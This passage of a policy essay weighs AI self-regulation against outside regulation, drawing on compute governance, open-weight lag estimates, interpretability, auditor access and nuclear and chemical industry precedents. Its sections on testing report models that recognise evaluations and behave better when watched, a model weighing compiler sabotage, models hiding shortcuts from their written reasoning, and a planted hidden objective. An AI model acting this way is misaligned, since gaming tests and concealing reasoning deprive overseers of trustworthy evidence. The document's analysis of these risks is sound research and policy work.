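A defender of self-regulation can argue that if the companies are powerful enough to capture a regulator, a law may add paperwork without adding safety. This is a serious reason to doubt that any particular agency will do well, but it is a weak argument for self-regulation, which puts the industry in control from the start. Even a captured agency leaves laws and records that courts, journalists and a later government can use against it.

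### Decisions by people nobody elected

The executives of a few companies decide how fast to develop AI, which abilities to build and when to release them, and these decisions affect people who have no say in them. Shareholders often cannot overrule the executives either. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, controls a majority of the votes at Meta.

OpenAI's experience suggests how weak internal checks can be. In November 2023 its nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of compute, and Altman was back within a week. The people who controlled the talent and the chips prevailed over those with formal authority. Whether this made OpenAI more or less safe is a separate question, and even someone who thinks the board was wrong to dismiss Altman could find it troubling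 that its decision could not stand.

Unelected executives make important decisions in every industry, and customers can reject the results. This answers the democratic argument well where a decision mainly affects customers, but less well for the release of a dangerous model, which nobody can reverse and which affects people who never bought anything. The democratic argument supports giving public authorities the last word, even if they then leave most decisions to the companies, but it doesn't settle what the rules should be.

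### Why a few companies may be easier to govern

Much of the same evidence can support the view that concentration makes outside checks easier. Belfield thinks international rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten companies, each of which does only one or two frontier training runs a year. Fewer rivals can also mean less pressure to race, as Armstrong and colleagues' model showed. Governments can also exert control through the supply of chips.

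Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make compute easier to regulate than data or algorithms:

- Compute is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.
- It is excludable. A government can keep a physical chip from a buyer, which is much harder to do with a file.
- It is quantifiable, since officials can count chips and calculate how many operations they perform.
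- Its supply chain is concentrated, so a rule that binds a few manufacturers can reach nearly every buyer.

Epoch AI's work shows that outsiders can detect data centres. Its researchers find them in satellite images and building permits, and often estimate a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. They say about 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. A government that can demand records should do much better.

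Sastry and colleagues describe how governments could use these properties. An international registry could record who owns each advanced chip, and companies could have to report large training runs. Governments could also require several parties to consent before a risky run. Belfield would go further and let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight.

### How a cloud provider could check its customers

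Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers act as intermediaries between regulators and developers, much as banks must identify their customers and report suspicious payments. A provider would verify each customer's identity, then use billing records and basic data about the hardware to estimate how much compute the customer has used and whether the job is training a model or running a finished one. The provider would report any job that crossed a legal threshold and could refuse service to a customer without the necessary licence.

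A provider would probably notice a large training run. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed, and training might achieve 40% of that. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would then take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips for a little over three months. A customer could try to hide the run by splitting it among ten providers. Each would see only 3,000 chips in use, so somebody would have to combine their records to detect the run.

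Providers currently have to see a customer's code and data to verify what data it used or whether it ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope further research will let customers prove these things without revealing their secrets. A regulator could therefore learn from the scheme that a frontier model exists, but not whether it is safe.

This check also depends on the compute provider being independent of the developer. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly use compute owned by their own corporate groups. OpenAI and Anthropic rent theirs, but from companies that have invested in them and would lose very large customers by cutting them off. Heim and colleagues therefore want the rules to also cover companies' use of their own compute, and somebody would have to regulate the providers.

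All of this helps the case for outside regulation much more than the case for self-regulation. A chip registry cannot make a developer obey a safety policy that the developer itself rewrites, unless someone else can act on what the registry shows. Chip makers and cloud companies might break antitrust law if they agreed among themselves not to supply a careless developer, but a government can require them to refuse.

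Compute may also become a less reliable point of control. Belfield's proposals assume that the most capable models will keep needing far more compute than others. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. The same 30,000 chips could then train it in 11 days, and cheaper hardware would let still more people train it. Sastry and colleagues add that some specialised models are dangerous despite needing little compute.

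Buyers also have reasons to evade controls, and compute is harder to detect when its owner is trying to hide it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that two separate methods gave about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, but it treats this estimate as reliable only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because of smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts China's current total at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews.

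### How control can be concentrated while capability spreads

Critics of self-regulation say both that a few companies control AI and that dangerous abilities spread beyond anyone's control. These claims can both be true if they describe different times. A few companies reach a new ability first, at enormous expense, and many people have something similar some months later, after other developers publish open-weight models.

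The length of the first period therefore matters, and estimates of it vary. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a general index. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Estimates of the lag therefore tend to be shorter just after a major open-weight release than just before one.

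Mozilla bases its estimate on the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. Epoch AI's longer estimate for hacking comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability, average | 4 months |
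| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

The range of three to eight months supports the two-stage picture, but it does not show the gap narrowing steadily. Epoch AI found that its measure of the gap widened slightly between October 2025 and the first half of 2026. CAISI's higher figure also suggests that public tests can overstate the abilities of open-weight models. All of these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but Raschka notes that a company may have had an equally good model in private for some time.

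A single dangerous skill can spread faster than the average. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports a test in which models tried to exploit flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April, and Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August, so on this test, a skill that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release was available from Z.AI about four months later. Anthropic ran the test and competes with Z.AI, but GLM-5.3 also ranks as the best open-weight model at hacking on Barry's broader measure.

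The second stage is gradual because running a model takes hardware as well as the model's weights. According to Tom's Hardware, the files for Kimi K3 are about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on one chip scored 23 points below the top model on the index Mozilla used. The need for hardware delays hobbyists more than organised criminal groups, which can rent it. Ordinary users can also pay a hosting company to run the model. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, were open-weight.

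Compute alone cannot explain why others catch up so quickly. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in each of the last two years for which Epoch AI has figures. At that pace, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute would be two years behind. The comparison is rough because the first estimate covers whole countries and the second a single company, but it suggests that Chinese developers make up much of the difference in other ways. The Institute for Progress thinks distillation is one of the main ones.

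How much a careful company can achieve depends on why others catch up. If they catch up largely by learning from released models, a company that delays a release by three months also delays the spread of its abilities by up to three months. If they would develop the same abilities anyway, the company mostly just loses customers by waiting, and the public has less time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has similar models. Both probably happen, but nobody knows in what proportion.

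On either view, outside checks have to work early. While only a few companies have a capability, a regulator knows whom to inspect and can still prevent a release. Once a competitor publishes the weights of a model with that capability, concentration no longer helps, because neither the leading companies nor a government can withdraw the model.

### Would licences entrench the same companies?

If regulation has to come early to work, licensing frontier developers is an obvious option. Many people worry that licensing would protect the leading companies, because compliance has fixed costs that weigh most on small firms. A $20 million safety review adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 40% to the cost of a $50 million one. The leaders would also help write the standards, and might present their own methods as the only responsible ones.

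The usual answer is to exempt everyone below a compute threshold. Belfield argues that firms able to train models above that threshold can easily afford the scrutiny, and that no start-up or academic group could raise the money for a frontier training run anyway. Heim and colleagues likewise expect little effect on competition from rules aimed at customers whose computing jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Compute ownership also became more concentrated in 2024 and 2025 without any licensing, so the cost of chips alone evidently keeps most competitors out.

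Compute thresholds become harder to defend as algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The model scored only slightly below GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of the previous August, on Epoch AI's index of general ability, but a licence requirement that applied only above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would not have covered it. Lowering the threshold to include such models would also bring in smaller developers, for whom compliance takes a larger share of spending. Legislators could base the threshold on measured ability instead, but a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it.

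Rules about release could entrench the leading companies more than paperwork costs would. A licence that required developers to be able to withdraw a model would rule out open weights, and open-weight models are the main cheap alternative to the leading companies' products. Legislators trying to prevent irreversible harm would then increase the concentration that makes companies hard to hold to account. Restricting open release only for models with specific dangerous abilities would preserve most of that competition.

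Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of controlling compute. They suggest exempting small-scale computing, periodically reviewing which hardware the rules cover, and attaching legal safeguards to every control. These precautions would limit how far licensing could extend beyond frontier developers. They would do less to constrain the frontier developers themselves, which could comply with almost any rule a government was willing to write.

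## Can anyone check what a model will do if its internals are opaque?

Any rule about dangerous abilities, whether a company or a government writes it, depends on someone finding out which models have them. This is difficult because developers cannot fully explain how their own models work, and the public cannot see much of what developers do know.

Because models are opaque, even an honest company might test a model at length, find nothing wrong, and announce that it is safe when it is not. A stronger commitment to honesty would not help, because the company already believes what it says. A dishonest company might find a serious fault, keep the result secret, and make the same announcement. Outsiders cannot tell either company from one whose model really is safe.

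Inspectors with access to the files could expose the insincere company, but they could do much less about the sincere company's mistake, because they would find the same reassuring test results that misled the company.

### How secrecy removes the reward for care

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described the "market for lemons", an idea King and Lenox later applied to industry codes. Suppose customers would pay 10 for a model they knew was carefully tested and 4 for one they knew was untested. A tested model costs 8 to produce and an untested one costs 3. If customers can tell them apart, a careful company earns 2 and a careless one earns 1, so testing is more profitable.

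If customers can't tell tested models from untested ones and half the companies are careful, they will pay the average value, 7. A careful company then loses 1 on each sale, while a careless one gains 4. The careful companies therefore stop testing, customers come to expect untested models and pay only 4, and every company earns 1 on each sale.

Outsiders can still learn something by testing how a model behaves. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published results from their own safety tests of each other's released models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a newer comparison by Gray Swan, a security start-up, of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while models from Google, Nvidia, Moonshot AI and others had double-digit rates. Customers who care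 about cheating can use these results to choose a model, which gives companies some incentive to reduce it.

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that companies first use their most advanced models internally, when the research community knows least about them. They found no public evidence on how carefully companies check such models before using them. AISI's leaders told the British prime minister in a letter of 30 November 2026 that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. They added that developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often cannot check whether developers keep to those limits.

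### Why a trained network is hard to read

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so an inspector can usually find the line that causes a fault. The rules inside a language model instead emerge as training adjusts its weights. Anyone with the weights can repeat every calculation the model performs, but the numbers have no labels to show what they contribute.

Trying to work out what each of a network's neurons represents mostly fails because a single neuron, a small unit that produces one number, often responds to several unrelated things. In a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

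The usual explanation is that a model needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons can hold only 1,000 completely independent patterns of activity, but far more that overlap slightly. Since most concepts are irrelevant to any given sentence, the overlaps rarely cause confusion. The model therefore spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

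Interpretability researchers try to separate these patterns. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the first network's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a very long list. Researchers label each pattern, for example "Texas" or "flattery", by looking at which texts produce it. The labels are human guesses, and the list may leave out patterns that matter.

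### What interpretability could establish by 2026

Interpretability can sometimes show how a model reached a particular answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found an intermediate step that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence that the step helped cause the answer.

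They also found that the model added two-digit numbers by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately. When they asked it how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, rather than the method it had used.

The method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts tested, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work. A frontier model handles enormous numbers of much longer requests. More importantly, to claim that a model is safe is largely to claim that something is absent. Although a researcher learns something important by finding a mechanism for deception, failing to find one may only mean that they looked in the wrong place.

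Simpler tools, such as probes, are easier to use at scale. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise the internal activity that accompanies, for example, a harmful request. In 2025 Google DeepMind researchers reported that probes detected harmful intent better than sparse autoencoders did, and they moved effort away from autoencoders. Google now includes probes among the safeguards on its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. But a probe detects only what its makers thought to look for and could collect examples of.

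Researchers can also use interpretability to check the results of other tests. Anthropic found internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with suspecting that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some cases, so its ordinary test results had been somewhat too favourable. An auditor who saw only the model's answers could not have run this experiment.

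None of this provides a way to certify a model. In November 2025 Bengio and colleagues judged that methods for monitoring models, including their internal computations, had substantial limitations. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) still described many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

### Why tests of behaviour fall short

Since nobody can understand a model's internals well enough to certify it, developers rely mainly on watching what it does. Suppose a company runs 10,000 realistic tests and sees no dangerous behaviour. By a standard statistical rule, the company can be 95% confident that the model behaves dangerously in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such tasks. If customers give the model a million similar tasks a day, it could still behave dangerously up to about 300 times a day.

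Even that limited assurance holds only if the tests resemble real use, and many do not. In November 2026 Anthropic warned that tests based on single prompts may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model might refuse a dangerous request made outright but answer it after the user has gradually changed the context.

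A test before release can also understate what a model will be able to do once users give it more computing power. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> training operations when a model answers in a single pass might take only 10<sup>24</sup> when it makes repeated attempts or reasons at greater length. A company that tested the smaller model only on single-pass answers could miss the ability.

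Models that recognise tests cause a deeper problem, because adding more tests of the same kind does not solve it. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A later OpenAI study, whose results are reported in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), measured how often six models wrote that they suspected a test. In one test, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model. In real use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, they did so in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes studied.

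Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.2 × 2%, or 0.4%, of runs. If it also suspects a test in 15% of real tasks, customers will see misbehaviour in 0.85 × 2%, or 1.7%, of tasks. The tests would understate the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of more than four, no matter how many the company ran.

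A model that mentions a possible test does not necessarily change its behaviour, and Mowshowitz finds evidence in both directions for Gemini 4 Argon. In one case he quotes, though, the suspicion clearly influenced the decision. Argon considered sabotaging a compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, but decided against it, explaining in its written reasoning that ["I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper"](S6). Testers would have recorded good behaviour, but Argon's stated reason would not apply where nobody was likely to publish the result.

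### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Most frontier models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can read these steps in plain language, which in some cases can help them check the model even though its network is opaque. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that sometimes ended software tests early to make its code appear to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read its reasoning caught 95%.

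The written steps can also leave out what influenced the answer. In another experiment from 2025, Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Exame reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since argued that this measure is too strict, because a hint can shape the written steps even if the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations classed as unfaithful under this measure were classed as faithful under others.

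Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of a simulated security task in which an earlier OpenAI model had broken the rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's account of the result does not explain why, but plausible justifications in the reasoning may have led the monitor to classify violations as acceptable.

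How a company trains a model affects how much its reasoning reveals. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a reward without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

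| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Wording in the reasoning that openly discussed shortcuts | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Somebody who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, but other signs suggested that it had grown. A perfect reader of the reasoning could have caught at most 88.8% of shortcuts at the start of the run and 63.6% at the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the change.

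The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google sells. Most shortcuts remained visible in the reasoning, so reading it was still worthwhile. But the finding fits a broader warning from Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He said in lectures in November 2026 that models sometimes respond to penalties by learning to cheat more cleverly. Rob Wiblin summarises the argument in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

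Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence only if developers avoid training models to make it look good. Google avoids training directly against its monitors and has urged other companies to do the same. This voluntary rule is reasonable but hard for outsiders to enforce, because a customer who reads a model's tidy reasoning cannot tell whether the model behaves well or has learned not to mention its shortcuts. A company can also break the rule by accident, as Google's case shows.

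Commercial pressure may weaken this evidence even if every company follows the rule. OpenAI researchers who compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra found that newer ones could more often solve hard problems without writing out the steps. They attributed this partly to the models' design and training and to efforts to save computing power. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but costs more to run, so a company that chose it for safety would have higher costs than its rivals.

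*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let an overseer catch a model doing something undesirable. It found that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### How much an auditor can see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues set out the main levels of auditor access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argued that auditors who can only send prompts and read answers cannot test a model rigorously.

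| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black box") | Try prompts and record the answers | Abilities and motives that its prompts do not bring out |
| Some internal data ("grey box") | Also see, for example, how likely the model thought each possible word was | Most of what produced those numbers |
| Weights and internal activity ("white box") | Also fine-tune the model, design stronger attacks, and use interpretability tools | How the company trained and tested the model |
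| Documents, data and staff ("outside the box") | Read internal test results, examine the training data, and question employees | Anything that the company does not know or does not reveal |

The last level can accompany any of the others. An auditor could interview every employee without having access to the weights, or study the weights without learning that the company had ignored a warning. Full access to the weights helps an auditor understand an opaque model, while documents and interviews mainly help uncover what the company keeps secret.

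An experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues shows the value of deeper access. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), they trained a model to pursue the concealed aim of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

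The result comes from one model with a single planted aim, and all the teams knew there was something to find. An aim that emerged by accident in a frontier model might be much harder to discover. The successful teams also relied partly on the training data, which even developers of open-weight models usually withhold, as the previous section explained.

For several years, auditors of frontier models had much less access than this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began with what it called informal pilots at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the early assessment of GPT-4, where METR said that a reliable judgment would require evaluators to experiment on the final version of the model, including by fine-tuning it themselves. By 2025 the access had improved. When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the company supplied internal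 documents, answered written questions and made key employees available for interviews.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this material, understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and publish their conclusions. The arrangement is also relevant to the White House Accord, whose signatories agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

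The six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms:

- METR publishes its own findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them.
- Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute a redaction in public, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.
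- Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models, known as their architecture, remain off limits.

Other evaluators have less freedom than METR, which is the only organisation in the highest of three access tiers that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. One of them, the nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.

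OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models; Transluce, which builds tools for understanding AI systems; and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

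It is much harder for a company to hide what it knows when evaluators can read internal documents, talk to staff and dispute redactions in public. They may notice that a public statement leaves out an alarming test, and a company that misused its power to redact would risk embarrassment. A company's request to delay publication is more worrying if it would hold back a criticism until after the company has released the model concerned.

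Some of the exclusions could also matter for safety. OpenAI's research suggests that architecture affects how much of a model's reasoning appears in its written steps, and METR cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models. Reuters quotes a person familiar with earlier dealings between evaluators and AI companies, who described a recurring problem in which information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

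UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The arrangement is weaker than banking supervision because the law requires banks to admit inspectors they did not choose, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators. Reuters reports that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, so METR's terms are better than its earlier ones, but they still depend on what a company was willing to grant.

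Official status alone does not guarantee better access. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full written reasoning of the models it was testing. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. It also worried that models from the same family could share blind spots, so an OpenAI monitor might miss another OpenAI model's errors.

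### Would a regulator see any more?

Defenders of self-regulation can reply, largely correctly, that a government inspector would find the same network just as unreadable. A law can force a company to hand over its weights, documents and failed tests, but it cannot give anyone the ability to understand them. Opacity is therefore a reason to distrust anyone's assurance that a model is safe, including a regulator's. Company secrecy is a more specific argument against self-regulation, because a regulator with legal powers could reduce it without the company's consent.

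Defenders can also point out that society accepts many things it cannot explain. People took aspirin for decades before the pharmacologist John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. American regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970, and scientists still do not fully understand how it steadies a patient's mood. Drug regulators mainly ask whether a medicine works and what harm it does, and they rely on trials that compare patients who take it with similar patients who do not. By the same reasoning, good tests might justify releasing a model that nobody understands.

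The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks a regulator must understand a model's internals before approving it, but it assumes that trial results will carry over to ordinary use. Drug trials are imperfect guides because volunteers may be healthier than later patients, and a rare side effect may appear only after millions of people have taken the drug. But a drug does not act differently because it is in a trial. A frontier model might, since such models often write that researchers may be watching.

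Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison. Their software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. The cars passed for years, until researchers measured their exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the deception, while a model might learn similar behaviour in training without its developer knowing. The remedy in both cases is to collect evidence from real use as well as from tests.

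Companies can check how their models behave in real use more easily than outsiders can, because they hold the records of what customers asked and how the models responded. METR's agreement with Anthropic excludes customer data. There are good privacy reasons for this, but it means the evaluators can't see the evidence least likely to be distorted by a model suspecting that it is being tested. Anthropic could let them study summaries or records from consenting customers. No such central record exists for an open-weight model.

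The medicines comparison has another weakness as a defence of self-regulation. Before a drug company can sell a new medicine, it has to submit its trial results to a regulator that can ask for more evidence or refuse approval. The comparison therefore supports approving models without fully understanding them only if someone other than the developer decides whether the evidence is good enough.

The most promising way to make test results trustworthy is to show that a model cannot deceive its testers. Google DeepMind tried this in 2025 in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, which measured whether models could work out their circumstances and get around oversight. A model that fails such tests very likely cannot carry out a deceptive plan in real use, so testers can place more trust in its good behaviour elsewhere. The paper made this case for the Gemini models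 of the time.

The argument depends on models remaining weak at these skills. By October 2026, Google could no longer rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without additional safeguards, was approaching the level at which a model might undermine or evade human oversight. Google can still argue that its monitoring would catch an attempt, but that requires much more trust in the monitoring than the 2025 argument did. Although the 2025 argument is least needed for less capable models, developers can still use it for them.

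## How have other dangerous industries regulated themselves?

If irreversible harm, spillover, concentration and opacity defeat self-regulation in AI, they should have caused trouble in other industries too. Nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and genetic engineering have all exposed outsiders to the risk of serious harm. In all four, companies or scientists have set some of their own safety rules, with very different results.

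### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to obeying stricter government rules. That December the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the first in-depth account of INPO, describes it as a surprising success. The companies were hostages of each other because another accident at any one plant could turn the public and lawmakers against them all.

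In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for oil companies and described its methods. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. The team studied the site's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks there, watching operators in a simulator and examining maintenance, training and management. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to aim only to satisfy a list. It also matched industry salaries, which government agencies rarely can.

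The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded every site from 1 (best) to 5. At an annual conference, its president read out the grades to the 26 chief executives in a closed room, and anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. The public never learned the grades, but Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that covers damage to its members' own plants, knew them and charged less for sites with top grades. It also required its members to belong to INPO or show they had equivalent oversight.

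These arrangements let INPO impose real penalties. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), its chief executive would approach the head of an unresponsive company, then the company's board if necessary, and could finally suspend the company's membership. INPO had never needed to suspend a member, but suspension would have made it hard for a company to get insurance.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, established its authority at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. From 1984 its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. When the company did too little, INPO sent more inspectors and stronger letters. Its expertise and persistence mattered a great deal, but the order to shut down the plant came from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission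 (NRC). Philadelphia Electric then submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

American plants improved under this system. According to INPO, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of its potential output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had both fallen by a factor of seven. Nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every nuclear operator was a member, which left no comparison group, and the NRC was also regulating the same plants.

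Safety was also profitable. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an INPO executive's estimate that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. INPO's 2010 budget was just under $1 million per reactor, so preventing one shutdown could pay for roughly ten years of dues.

Critics doubted that the system was as strict as it looked. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. In 2002, despite more than twenty years of INPO inspections, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Lochbaum (2017) writes that a breach could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island, and that managers had repeatedly obstructed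 cleaning and inspection because of cost and pressure to restart the reactor.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public's trust in chemical companies was already falling, and most people did not distinguish between companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, its self-regulation programme, in 1989 and required all its members to take part.

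King and Lenox describe six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes called for companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check these reports. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

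To find out whether the codes reduced pollution, King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register in which American factories report their emissions. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much pollution to expect from a facility of a given size and type, and compared each facility's reported emissions with that estimate.

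Members of Responsible Care polluted more than expected for their size and type of business. In the simplest analysis they also improved more slowly than non-members, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. Their firmer conclusion, mentioned earlier, was that members improved no faster than non-members. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that the code had not caused.

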